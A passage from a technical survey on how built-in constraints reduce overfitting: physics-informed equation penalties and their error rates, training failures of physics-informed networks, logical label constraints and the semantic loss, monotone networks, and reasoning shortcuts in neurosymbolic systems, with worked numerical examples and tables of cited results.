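The first term measures the fit to the data. The second adds up the squares of f and its derivatives up to order s, so it penalises functions that vary sharply. The third, the equation penalty, integrates the square of the residual D(f) − g over the domain. The residual is the amount by which f fails to satisfy the equation D(f) = g. For a vibrating string, D(f) is ∂²f/∂t² − ∂²f/∂x² and g is any outside force.

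The smoothness term matters because an equation in several variables usually has infinitely many solutions. The equation for a string's motion, for example, has a different solution for each shape the string can start in. *Complexity Dependent Error Rates for Physics-Informed Statistical Learning via the Small-Ball Method* (Marcondes, 2026) cites earlier work in which learners with only the data and equation terms could overfit, and ridge regularisation prevented this.

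In *Physics-informed machine learning as a kernel method*, Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2024) proved that physics-informed learning with linear equations is ordinary kernel regression, with a kernel that depends on the equation. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) points out that, since the objective has a single minimiser, any algorithm that reaches it gives the same function. This includes neural networks, if they reach it.

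Doumèche (2026), in *Minimax Rates for imperfect Physics-Informed Regression*, bounds the excess risk of this learner by a constant times

λρ² + μδ² + σ²N/n

Here ρ bounds the size of the target and its derivatives, δ (the modelling error) bounds the target's residual, σ² is the noise variance and N is the effective dimension. The λ and μ terms are bias, and the last term is variance. Raising μ lowers N and adds bias only if δ is above zero, meaning the equation is not exactly true.

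### One dimension fewer

The motion of a string with no outside force is the sum of a wave travelling left and a wave travelling right, u₁(x + t) + u₂(x − t). The motion depends on two variables, position x and time t, but u₁ and u₂ are each functions of only one. Likewise, the steady temperature inside a metal plate depends only on the temperatures along its edge. A model with the equation built in, but not the initial or boundary values, therefore has to learn functions of d − 1 variables instead of a function of all d.

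Without the equation, the best possible excess risk is proportional to n^(−2s/(2s+d)), where d is the number of input variables and s is the number of derivatives the target has. For two classes of exact equations, elliptic and hyperbolic, Doumèche proves a rate of n^(−2s/(2s+d−1)), sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. With s = 4 and d = 2, the rate improves from n^(−0.8) to n^(−0.889). Ignoring constants, this cuts the excess risk at n = 10,000 by a factor of about 2.3, the same reduction as increasing the number of examples to about 28,000 without the equation.

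Some equations express symmetries. For example, f satisfies ∂f/∂t + ∂f/∂x = 0 when shifting x and t by the same amount leaves f unchanged. Doumèche compares the loss of a dimension to Tahmasebi and Jegelka's result that a continuous symmetry also lowers the dimension d.

An equation in a single input variable typically leaves only a few unknown constants, as for the spring, so the benefit is larger. The simplest case in *Physics-informed machine learning* is the equation f′ = 0, whose solutions are constants. If the equation is true, the excess risk falls as n⁻¹ instead of n^(−2/3), a tenfold difference at 1,000 examples. *Physics-informed kernel learning* (2024) measured the n⁻¹ rate in a simulation where the equation left two unknown constants.

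In *Fast Learning Rates for Physics-Informed Kernel Methods*, Brogat-Motte, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues (2026) let the learner measure derivatives as well as values, and the error in their examples falls at rates between n^(−1/4) and n^(−1/2). Cutting the error to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much data at the slower rate and 100 times as much at the faster one. *Physics-informed learning under mixing* (2025) proves that when successive measurements depend on each other, a correct equation can restore the best rate for independent data once the sample is large enough.

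### The modelling-error threshold

Real equations leave things out, such as friction or small forces. One might expect an equation with a small fixed error to keep helping a little at every sample size. Doumèche proves that this is false whenever the target is smoother than the equation requires. If r is the order of the equation (the highest derivative in it), the equation can improve the convergence rate only while δ is below a threshold proportional to

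n^(−(s−r)/(2s+d))

Above the threshold, no learner can use the equation to lower the worst-case error by more than a constant factor. The theorem covers every linear equation with bounded coefficients and some nonlinear ones, including Burgers' equation for simple fluid flow.

The proof uses a grid of small bumps. Take s = 4, r = 2, d = 2, noise of variance 1 and 59,049 examples (3¹⁰), and ignore constants. Divide a square domain into a 3 × 3 grid, and let the true function have a bump in only some of the nine cells. Each cell contains about 6,561 examples, which determine the function's height there to within about 1/√6,561 = 1/81. If the bumps are 1/81 high, any learner will often be wrong about which cells have one.

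Each differentiation multiplies the height of a bump this wide by about 3, so the fourth derivatives are about 81/81 = 1, the most that a smoothness limit of ρ = 1 allows, and the second derivatives are about 9/81 = 1/9. A second-order equation that may be wrong by 1/9 cannot rule out any of these functions, so it doesn't help the learner choose between them. The formula gives the same threshold, 59,049^(−0.2) = 1/9. With more data, the hardest functions to learn have narrower and much lower bumps with smaller second derivatives, so the threshold falls.

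For s = 4, r = 2 and d = 2, it falls by a factor of 1.58 for each tenfold increase in data:

| Examples | Threshold for any gain in rate | Modelling error for nearly the full gain | Full gain (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.251 | 0.100 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.158 | 0.046 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 2.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.063 | 0.010 | 3.4 |

An equation with a modelling error of 0.1 gives roughly the full gain at 1,000 examples, part of it at 10,000 and none from 100,000 upwards. These figures leave out constants, so the sample sizes are only illustrative. As in the break-even rule for the equal-weights constraint, the more data there is, the smaller the error must be for the constraint to help.

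### Elliptic and hyperbolic equations

Below the threshold, the gain depends on the type of equation. Elliptic equations describe steady states, such as the temperature of the plate, and hyperbolic equations describe travelling waves.

An approximately enforced wave equation rules out less than an approximately enforced elliptic equation, because it penalises some fine ripples only weakly. For a ripple cos(ax + bt), the residual of the elliptic equation ∂²f/∂x² + ∂²f/∂t² = 0 has size a² + b², while the residual of the wave equation ∂²f/∂x² − ∂²f/∂t² = 0 has size |a² − b²|. With a = 10 and b = 9, these are 181 and 19. The elliptic penalty is large for fine ripples in every direction. The wave penalty is zero when a = b, because those ripples are exact solutions, but it is also small when a and b are nearly equal.

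This changes the rate only if the order of the equation is lower than the number of variables. For two variables and second-order equations, the rates agree up to logarithmic factors. For three variables and s = 4, exact equations of either type roughly halve the excess risk at n = 10,000. To get nearly all of that gain, the modelling error has to be below about 0.46 times the threshold for an elliptic equation and 0.34 times for a hyperbolic one.

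Doumèche's elliptic results require d < 2r, and both sets of results require constant coefficients. For diffusion equations, which are neither elliptic nor hyperbolic, the paper proves only the general threshold.

### Tuning the penalty by validation

The best μ depends on δ, which is usually unknown. Doumèche shows that a held-out sample can be used to choose μ without knowing δ. The learner fits half the data with every combination of λ and μ on a grid whose values double at each step, then keeps the fit with the lowest error on the other half. With 10,000 examples, this takes 210 fits. The grid includes μ = 0, so the learner can drop a bad equation. The error shrinks at the same rate as if δ were known, but with a larger constant and an extra term proportional to (log log n)/n. The method still requires s and ρ to be known, and the noise must not have heavy tails.

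In simulations of the string, Doumèche compared learners with and without the equation on 100 to 10 million examples. When the physics was exact, the error with the equation fell to 0.19 times the error without it at 10 million examples. A separate experiment added a rough disturbance to the target. The equation lowered the error by only about 20% when the modelling error was a tenth of the threshold for n = 10,000, and made almost no difference when the modelling error equalled that threshold.

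These results agree with the theory but don't test it closely. In the experiment with the disturbance, Doumèche chose the penalties using test error instead of validation error, and the grid was too narrow for the largest samples. For the undisturbed string, the theorem's guarantee would require about 4.5 × 10²⁸ examples.

### Other ways to count what the equation leaves free

Koshizuka and Sato measure the saving in a way that also works for nonlinear equations. They write the function as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions and consider the set of all weight vectors for which the function satisfies the equation, called an affine variety. For a linear equation, this set is a flat subspace. For a nonlinear one, it can be curved, like a circle in a plane, which is one-dimensional although each of its points has two coordinates. The dimension of the set is the number of weights minus the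 number of independent conditions that the equation imposes on them near a typical point.

Their upper bound on the squared error of the weights grows with the dimension of this set and only logarithmically with the number of coefficients. It falls as 1/√n, more slowly than the 1/n of least squares in the spring example, so it probably overstates the error in large samples. They tested the idea on equations that they had approximated on grids, with ridge regression as the control:

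| Equation | Coefficients | Dimension | Test error, ridge regression | Test error, with equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli, linear | 200 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.011 |
| Bernoulli, nonlinear | 200 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.013 |
| Diffusion, linear | 4,010 | 10 | 2.21 | 1.13 |
| Diffusion, linear | 8,020 | 20 | 2.14 | 0.79 |
| Diffusion, nonlinear | 2,010 | 10 | 1.12 | 0.26 |
| Diffusion, nonlinear | 4,020 | 20 | 1.11 | 0.22 |

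The equation helped in every row, and it helped most where the starting value was the only unknown left. But the dimension doesn't predict the size of the gain well. At dimension 10, the equation halved the error in the linear diffusion problem but cut it to less than a quarter in the nonlinear one.

Marcondes studies linear equations and measures complexity locally, by how well functions near the target can fit noise. If the model has q coefficients and the equation leaves k of them free, the bound on the root-mean-square error falls from a multiple of √(q/n) to the same multiple of √(k/n). For example, polynomials of degree up to 9 in both position and time have 100 coefficients, and the heat equation leaves 10 free, so the bound on the squared error falls by a factor of 10.

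Marcondes also compares soft and hard constraints. If the equation is true, the soft penalty has the same error bound as the hard constraint once the penalty's strength passes a level that doesn't depend on the sample size n. If the equation is slightly false, the two bounds still differ only by a constant factor, but the penalty's strength must stay within a range that depends on the unknown modelling error. A slightly false equation helps only while its squared residual is below a multiple of 1/n, so the tolerable residual shrinks 3.2-fold for each tenfold increase in data. This is faster than in Doumèche's example because the number of coefficients here stays fixed as the data grow. These results compare only upper bounds on the error, and they don't cover ordinary neural networks, whose hidden layers are also trained.

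Otchere and Shields (2026), in *Effective Dimensionality as an Operator Invariant*, do consider such networks. They call the equation an implicit regulariser, although it enters as an added penalty. Near the true weights, they approximate the expected test error as

σ²(1 + d_eff/n) + bias

where d_eff is an effective dimension that adds up the squares of the shrinkage factors instead of the factors themselves. As in the ten-weight example, the bias from errors in the equation at first grows as the square of the penalty strength, then levels off.

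They then computed d_eff for trained networks with between 150 and more than 30,000 weights. It was about 1.10 for a first-order equation, 2.00 for a second-order one and 3.00 for a third-order one, almost regardless of the architecture. These values are close to the number of constants each equation leaves free. The measurements confirm the count of free directions, but they used no noisy data, so they don't test the predicted fall in error.

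### Wrong equations compared with weight decay

When an equation may be wrong, the useful comparison is again with weight decay. Liu and Chowdhury (2023) made this comparison in *Deep Learning with Physics Priors as Generalized Regularizers* for two equations, one describing a chemical reaction and the other convection, in which a flow carries a quantity along at a fixed speed. They generated data with one value of the coefficient (the reaction rate or the speed) and trained networks with a penalty that used a different value.

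| Data | Coefficient in the penalty | Test error, no regularisation | Weight decay | Approximate equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction 1 | 5 | 0.0187 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 |
| Reaction 1 | 15 | 0.0187 | 0.0036 | 0.0023 |
| Reaction 2 | 15 | 0.0188 | 0.0040 | 0.0017 |
| Reaction 2 | 25 | 0.0188 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Convection 1 | 25 | 0.0785 | 0.0433 | 0.0129 |
| Convection 1 | 35 | 0.0785 | 0.0433 | 0.0116 |
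| Convection 2 | 45 | 0.637 | 0.511 | 0.0157 |
| Convection 2 | 55 | 0.637 | 0.511 | 0.0116 |

The approximate equation beat weight decay in seven of the eight rows, by a factor of more than 30 in the last two. In the first row it beat no regularisation but lost to weight decay, so without the weight decay control, that result would have looked like a success for the physics. The comparison somewhat favours the equations, because the networks with an equation penalty also trained on the equation's initial and boundary conditions, while the others had only the measurements.

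### Equation penalties can make training harder

Everything so far assumes that training finds the minimum of the objective. In the spring example, this gets harder as the penalty gets stronger. The curvature of the objective in a direction of strength m is proportional to n + λm. With λ = 1, the curvature is 611 times as large in the steepest direction as in the directions of the true solution, and with λ = 100 it is 61,010 times as large. The steepest direction limits the step size of gradient descent, so the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to this ratio. Raising λ from 1 to 100 therefore makes training about 100 times slower, while lowering the effective dimension from 7.8 to 2.2. Weight decay doesn't slow training in this way here because it adds the same curvature in every direction.

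Neural networks have a further difficulty because their objective is not convex. In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) trained networks to solve equations from only the initial and boundary conditions, with a penalty on the residual at a finite set of places and times, called collocation points. For convection at speeds of 20, 30 and 40, the relative errors were 75%, 90% and 96%, although the exact solution is just a moving sine wave. Raising the speed or the penalty strength made the loss surface more rugged. Weakening the penalty made it smoother, but the solutions then violated the equation.

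The networks were large enough to represent the solution. When Krishnapriyan and colleagues began training with a low speed in the equation and gradually raised it, the errors fell to 1%, 2% and 5%. For an equation that combines reaction and diffusion, they trained the networks to predict one short time step after another instead of the whole period at once, which lowered errors from 51–96% to about 1–2%.

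Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, instead attribute PINN failures to overfitting. They measured the residual at the collocation points used for training and at 10,000 random points. When a network failed on convection at speed 50, the loss fell at the collocation points but stayed high elsewhere, and plots of the residual showed dips exactly at the collocation points. The network's output was zero over most of the domain. Zero satisfies the convection equation, so the network only had to connect it to the initial wave, and most of the error in that transition lay between the collocation points.

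In the spring example, if we check the equation at only ten points in time, it imposes ten conditions on 33 coefficients and leaves 23 directions free instead of two. We need at least 31 points to leave only the true solutions.

On this account, ordinary regularisation should help, and it did. Weight decay fixed the failure at speed 50 with the same collocation points. An L1 penalty also stopped the overfitting but left a large error, perhaps because it removed too many weights. A penalty on how sharply the residual changes between neighbouring points worked best. So an equation penalty does not always replace weight decay, and can itself need regularising.

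Another proposed remedy was to compute with 64-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Andersen and Matsubara found that this was not enough for the wave equation with 144 collocation points inside the domain, although earlier work had succeeded with 10,201. Adding their residual penalty made 144 points sufficient. For the Allen–Cahn equation, which has sharp fronts, errors were high at both training and test points, which indicates a real optimisation problem. 64-bit numbers did help there. With both remedies, they reached relative errors between 0.0005% and 0.04% on four standard test equations. The best earlier results they list had errors between 0.6% and 1.6% and used 2 to 24 times as many points.

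Either explanation could account for the success of gradual training. A network that starts near the right solution may avoid a bad region of the loss surface, or it may converge to the right function among several that fit the collocation points.

For linear equations with constant coefficients, Doumèche's kernel method largely avoids both problems. Its objective is convex, and for simple domains it integrates the equation penalty exactly instead of sampling it at collocation points, which would leave gaps. It fitted 10 million measurements of the string in 5.6 seconds on one core of a laptop processor. But the number of coefficients grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the method is practical only for problems with few variables.

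## Logical rules and constraints on the answers

Many known facts restrict which answers can be right together. If event A came before event B, and B came before C, then A came before C, so a program that works out the order of events in a news story should never give three answers that break this rule. A designer can penalise violations during training or exclude violating answers at prediction time. Wang, He and colleagues (2023) compare the two methods in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* and find that they lower error for different reasons.

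### Two uses of one rule

Three events form three pairs, and each pair is labelled "before" or "after", which gives eight labellings. Two of them are circular and therefore impossible. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 that A came before B, 0.8 that B came before C, but only 0.4 that A came before C, and treats the three answers as independent. The two impossible labellings have probabilities 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432 and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.008. The model's violation is the total probability it gives to impossible labellings, which is 0.44 here. The simplest training penalty adds λ × 0.44 to the loss.

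The logarithmic form of the penalty is −ln(1 − 0.44) = 0.58. This is the semantic loss, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) derived from a list of axioms in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*. For example, making a rule stricter must never lower the loss, and rewriting a rule in an equivalent form must not change it. If the rule only states the correct label, the loss must equal the usual logarithmic loss for that label. They proved that only this function and its multiples satisfy all the axioms.

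Either penalty raises the 0.4 but also lowers the 0.9 and the 0.8, because any of the three answers could be the wrong one.

At prediction time, choosing the more likely answer for each pair separately gives "before, before, after", which is impossible. If we exclude the two circular labellings, the most probable of the remaining six is "before, before, before". Its probability rises from 0.288 to 0.288/0.56 = 0.51.

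### Learning from unlabelled examples

Like Abu-Mostafa's hints, the penalty needs no labels, so Xu and colleagues used it to train digit classifiers on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Their rule was that exactly one of the ten digits is correct. The penalty treats each of the network's outputs as a separate yes/no event, so it is low only if one output is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. With two classes, it is 0.69 when the network gives each class 50% and 0.20 when it gives one class 90%. The penalty therefore pushes the network to classify unlabelled images confidently.

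With 100 labelled images, the semantic loss raised test accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. When every training image was labelled, accuracy barely changed (from 99.34% to 99.36%), so the gain came from the unlabelled images.

However, the experiment is weak evidence for the value of logic. A classifier that picks the most probable digit already gives exactly one answer. As a control, Xu and colleagues tried an entropy penalty, which discourages uncertain predictions without using any rule. It reached 96.3%, about nine tenths of the gain. They point out that the penalty has no obvious counterpart for more complicated rules, such as requiring a set of answers to form a consistent ranking.

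### How a penalty narrows the gap

Wang and colleagues analyse training that minimises

error + λ × violation

where the error is the average probability on wrong labels and the violation is the average probability on forbidden ones.

The first step is to show that the chosen model violates the rule little more than the available model that violates it least. Error lies between 0 and 1, so the chosen model's error can be lower than that model's by at most 1, while each unit of extra violation adds λ to the objective. The chosen model's violation therefore exceeds the minimum by at most 1/λ. With λ = 20 and a minimum of zero, the chosen model puts at most 5% of its probability on forbidden labels.

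A penalty for breaking a logical rule confines training to models with few violations. This smaller class never fits random noise better than the full class and usually fits it worse, which lowers the upper limit on the gap between training and test error. The penalty helps most when few of the available models obey the rule, and helps little when nearly all of them do, because it then excludes very few.

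Wang and colleagues calculate the reduction for a linear classifier with c labels, one of which the rule always excludes. Without the rule, the limit on the gap includes a term √(c/m), where m is the number of labelled examples. With the rule, the term becomes

½ × [√(c/m) + √((c − a)/m)]

where a is the variance of the inputs in each direction plus the squared length of their mean. The inputs have length at most 1, so a is at most 1. Excluding one label of ten then lowers the term by at most 2.6%, the same as having about 5% more labelled data. Excluding one of three lowers it by at most 9%, the same as about 21% more data. These savings are small, as one might expect from a rule that removes a single label. They are also savings in an upper limit on the gap, not necessarily in the error itself.

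### What the penalty costs

The penalty also pulls the solution away from the most accurate model. Let V₀ be the violation of the most accurate available model, and V_min the lowest violation of any available model. Wang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the penalty raises the error by at most

λ × (V₀ − V_min)

This follows because the chosen model has the lowest total of error and penalty. If its error is higher than that of the most accurate model, its penalty must be lower by at least as much, and the penalty can't be lower by more than λ × (V₀ − V_min). For λ = 2, V₀ = 3% and V_min = 1%, the chosen model's error is at most 4 percentage points higher. If the most accurate model also violates the rule least, the chosen model's error is no higher. This is nearly the case when the rule is correct and the network is flexible enough to approximate the truth.

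Even a correct rule can make a less flexible model much worse. Suppose a camera photographs foxes by day and badgers by night, but the images are too blurred to show which animal is present or whether it is day or night. Foxes appear in 60% of the images. A rule uses the time stamp, which the classifier does not receive, to forbid "badger" by day and "fox" by night. The rule always permits "rabbit", although no rabbits appear in the images.

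A classifier that always answers "fox" is wrong 40% of the time and breaks the rule 40% of the time, so its total is 0.4 + 0.4λ. One that always answers "rabbit" is wrong every time but never breaks the rule, so its total is 1. The two totals are equal at λ = 1.5, where the second classifier's extra error of 0.6 is the maximum the bound allows. Above 1.5, training selects "rabbit".

Unlabelled data help with the violation part of the objective. With only a few unlabelled inputs, a model might satisfy the rule on those inputs but violate it elsewhere, as a physics-informed network can satisfy its equation only at the collocation points. Thousands more would mostly prevent this. They would not reduce the term λ × (V₀ − V_min), because it comes from the objective rather than from sampling error.

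### Excluding answers at prediction time

A prediction-time rule can also be soft, subtracting a penalty μ from the score of every forbidden label. This multiplies the label's probability by e^(−μ) before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. An infinite μ excludes the label completely.

Wang and colleagues show that applying a rule at prediction time, with μ fixed, doesn't change their measure of how well the models can fit noise. On their analysis, such a rule is therefore not regularisation. It corrects mistakes the model has already made, including ones unrelated to overfitting.

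Whether it helps depends on how often the true labels themselves break the rule, which they call the noise rate. Real events can't happen in a circle, but a tired annotator may still label them that way. If V is the model's violation, the average logarithmic loss falls by at least

V × (1 − e^(−μ)) − μ × noise rate

The left-hand part is how much the loss falls when probability moves to permitted labels, and the right-hand part is how much it rises on examples whose true label is forbidden. For small μ, the difference is about μ × (V − noise rate), so a mild rule lowers the loss if the model breaks the rule more often than the true data do. Wang and colleagues prove that a mild rule helps only in that case.

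Suppose a model puts 10% of its probability on forbidden labels, and the correct label is forbidden in 2% of cases (the noise rate). Setting μ = 1.6 lowers the loss by at least 0.048, and the loss is guaranteed to fall for any positive μ up to about 5. Excluding forbidden labels completely would give the correct label zero probability in those 2% of cases, making the average logarithmic loss infinite. If the model put only 1% of its probability on forbidden labels, any positive μ would increase the loss.

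### Why the two methods pull in opposite directions

When the rule is always true, complete exclusion lowers the logarithmic loss by exactly the semantic loss. In the example with three events, if the true order is "before, before, before", the loss falls from 1.24 to 0.66, and the difference is the 0.58 calculated earlier. Training with the exclusion already in place therefore minimises

logarithmic loss − semantic loss

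while a training penalty minimises the logarithmic loss *plus* λ times the semantic loss. Wang and colleagues conclude that training with exclusion encourages violations. That seems slightly too strong. The difference between the two losses depends only on how the model divides its probability among the permitted labels, so the objective is indifferent to how much it puts on forbidden ones. This indifference is still useful, because a limited model doesn't have to spend any of its flexibility on avoiding answers that the rule will remove anyway.

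In the camera example, a classifier trained with the ordinary logarithmic loss would give 60% to "fox" and 40% to "badger" for every image. Excluding the forbidden label then makes every answer correct. The classifier that always answers "rabbit" never violates the constraint, so this exclusion can't correct it.

If the rule is always true and the best unconstrained model violates it at all, a model trained with both a penalty and complete exclusion has a lower logarithmic loss than that model, whatever the strength of the penalty. But under complete exclusion no model gives any probability to forbidden labels, so the penalty has no effect and no longer narrows the gap. A weaker exclusion allows some of both effects.

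When a rule is noisy, adding exclusion after penalised training can be pointless or harmful. If the penalty weight λ is at least 1/(noise rate − V_min), the trained model already breaks the rule no more often than the true data do. With V_min = 0, this threshold is λ = 50 for a noise rate of 2% and λ = 10 for a noise rate of 10%.

Training with exclusion also takes more computation. For rules that link many answers, no known method computes the probability of satisfying the rule quickly in every case, so people often use approximations during training.

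### Monotonicity

Some rules are simple enough to build into the architecture exactly. One is monotonicity, which requires that the output never falls when a given input rises. For example, a higher dose of a drug should not lower its predicted toxicity.

*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) describes a network whose output must rise with its input. Each connection has its own learned curve instead of a single weight. The curve is a weighted sum of overlapping bumps, and it rises if each bump's coefficient is larger than the one before. The network learns an unconstrained number ω for each bump and adds e^ω to the previous coefficient to get the next. Since e^ω is always positive, the curve rises whatever values training finds. The other weights are positive for the same reason, and a chain of rising functions also rises, so ordinary gradient descent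 cannot break the rule.

They tested it on randomly generated polynomials with positive coefficients, which increase as any input increases. The table gives the median squared test error over 21 splits of the data. The last column shows the results for an earlier monotone design.

| Inputs | Unconstrained network | Monotone version | Smooth min-max network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
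| 4 | 105.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 16,063 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The size of the gap is misleading. The targets lie between 0 and 1, so always predicting 0.5 would give a squared error of at most 0.25. The unconstrained network therefore failed completely at four and six inputs, and weight decay might also have prevented this failure. On six real data sets, the monotone version performed about as well as other monotone networks, so the comparison provides little evidence of how much monotonicity itself contributes.

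Monotone networks may also need to be larger. Krasnov and colleagues prove that a monotone network can group data the same way as another network, but may need up to twice as many output features. For example, x² falls and then rises between −1 and 1, so a monotone network can't output it. It can instead output x² + 2x and 2x, which both rise over that range and whose difference is x².

### Obeying the rule with the wrong meanings

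In neurosymbolic systems, a neural network recognises concepts in the input, and a fixed logical rule then computes the answer from them. Usually only the answers have labels. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. If its network reports every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops whenever it should. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might fail to stop for pedestrians.

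A reasoning shortcut is a model that fits the training labels as well as possible and obeys every rule but has learned the wrong concepts. Such a model isn't overfitting, because its answers can be just as accurate on new data of the same kind as on the training data, so more data of that kind may not help.

Marconato and colleagues count shortcuts by listing every way of misreading the concepts that still gives the right answer on all the training examples. A small case comes from Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*. A network sees pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and learns only from their sums. The training set contains four combinations: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums fix the meanings of 0 and 1. The other two allow three readings of the digits 2, 3 and 4:

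- 2, 3 and 4, which is correct;
- 3, 2 and 3;
- 4, 1 and 2.

Adding the combination 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct reading.

In a larger test, Marconato and colleagues trained on 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. A network could read 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 and 6 as 5, and 8 as 7, and still get the right sum for every even pair in the training set. With the semantic loss, the network had an F1 score of 99.3 out of 100 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits. F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of cases detected. Two other neurosymbolic systems scored 85.1 and 98.1 on the sums, and at most 0.3 on the digits.

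Architecture can remove some shortcuts. When a single network read both images together, between 83% and 100% of the well-trained models had shortcuts despite the logical rule, even with all 100 pairs in the training set. Such a network can output "1 and 4" for every pair that adds up to 5. With the same training set, none of the models had shortcuts when the architecture read each image separately. With weight sharing, the same network reads each image, so 0 + 0 = 0 fixes the meaning of 0, then 0 + 1 = 1 fixes the meaning of 1, and so on. However, reading each digit separately did not prevent shortcuts in the test with only 16 pairs.

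### Rules that a model satisfies trivially

An if-then rule holds whenever its "if" part is false. Takemura and Inoue removed the labels from all images of the digit 6 and instead gave the learner the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. Suppose the network gives probability 0.3 to "9" for the rotated image and 0.1 to "6" for the original. The violation is 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.27. Slightly lowering the probability of "9" reduces the violation three times as much as raising the probability of "6" by the same amount, so training mostly makes the network less likely to classify the rotated image as a 9.

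The network trained with the semantic loss never labelled a rotated 6 in the test set as "9", but it also recognised none of the sixes. Although the rule was broadly correct, using it as a penalty reduced overall accuracy to 76.1%, compared with 88.4% for a network trained without it.

Takemura and Inoue's method writes the rules as a matrix in which every network output corresponds to one logical statement. It recognised 92.3% of the sixes, but only 42.4% on a second collection of digits. They attribute its success partly to this correspondence, but acknowledge that it can't be the whole explanation because another system with the same correspondence recognised no sixes.

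### Remedies for reasoning shortcuts

One remedy is to add rules or tasks until only the correct meanings fit. In the task with digits from 0 to 4, the matrix method's digit accuracy was 41.1% with the original four sums, 68.3% after adding 0 + 2 = 2, and 99.5% after adding two more. The first added sum already ruled out every reading except the correct one, so a unique solution doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Several other systems stayed below 28% even with all seven sums. In another test, Marconato and colleagues trained networks to predict both the sum and the product of two digits. Digit scores were close to zero with addition alone and above 98 with both tasks.

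Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use a logic solver to check before training whether the rules allow more than one reading. If they do, the designer can add rules or labels until only one remains. The check can miss readings that break the solver's assumptions. If the solver assumes that no two digits share a meaning, it will find a single reading of the original four sums, but a network could still read both 2 and 4 as 3. The problem is also coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast for every set of rules.

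Such an analysis can also predict where shortcuts will occur. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) trained networks on arithmetic with digits and found 94 shortcuts, all where the product was zero. Zero times anything is zero, so the label doesn't determine the other digit. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved as zero had, all the shortcuts occurred with 7 instead.

A few concept labels can replace extra rules. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) labelled one image of each digit. Their network turns images into points and classifies a new image by its distance to the labelled points, called prototypes. They compared this method with other remedies on the task with 16 digit pairs. The table gives F1 scores on the digits for three neurosymbolic systems, this time out of 1.

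| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Also reconstruct the image | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Encourage equal use of all digits | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Label every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| These three together | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| One labelled image per digit, with prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The prototypes contribute to digit accuracy as well as the labels. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia instead pretrained ordinary networks on the same labelled images, plus altered copies, digit accuracy reached only 51% to 64% on these systems, compared with 95% to 98% with prototypes. With the semantic loss, prototypes lowered accuracy on the sums only from 99% to 97%, but the F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.74, which suggests that predictions became much worse for some sums.

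Results on real driving scenes are much weaker. With 126 labelled images, prototypes raised the concept score from 0.08 to 0.16. Marconato and colleagues used far more concept labels in their own driving experiment. The concept score rose from 39.4 to 60.5 out of 100, but the score on driving decisions fell from 71.4 to 68.2. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), describes finding effective remedies that don't require extensive labelling as an open problem.

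## Whether the content of the constraint matters or only the lost freedom

A true constraint gives a learner knowledge of the task, but it also reduces the learner's freedom to fit noise. A false constraint of the same size reduces that freedom just as much. So when a network with built-in structure overfits less than one without it, the knowledge may have contributed little to the improvement.

The usual comparison can be misleading, as the ten-weight example shows. Suppose the ten true weights are still equal and there are still 20 examples, but the noise variance is 4 instead of 1. Suppose also that the designer requires the weight vector to be a multiple of a randomly chosen direction instead of requiring equal weights. Like the equal-weights constraint, this removes nine of the ten directions. A random direction captures on average a tenth of the squared length of w*, so the bias is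 0.9.

| Method | Gap between test and training error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 4.0 | 2.00 |
| Random direction | 0.4 | 1.10 |
| Always predicting zero | 0 | 1.00 |
| Weight decay, best strength | 1.3 | 0.67 |
| Equal weights (true) | 0.4 | 0.20 |

The random constraint narrows the gap exactly as much as the true one and nearly halves the excess risk of least squares. But it does worse than weight decay, and even worse than predicting zero for every input, so its improvement over least squares does not show that it contains useful knowledge.

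If lost freedom explains the benefit of structure, a false constraint that removes as much freedom as a true one should help about as much, and well-tuned weight decay should help nearly as much as either. If the content matters, the false constraint should do much worse than the true one and, with enough data, worse than no constraint at all.

### No free lunch

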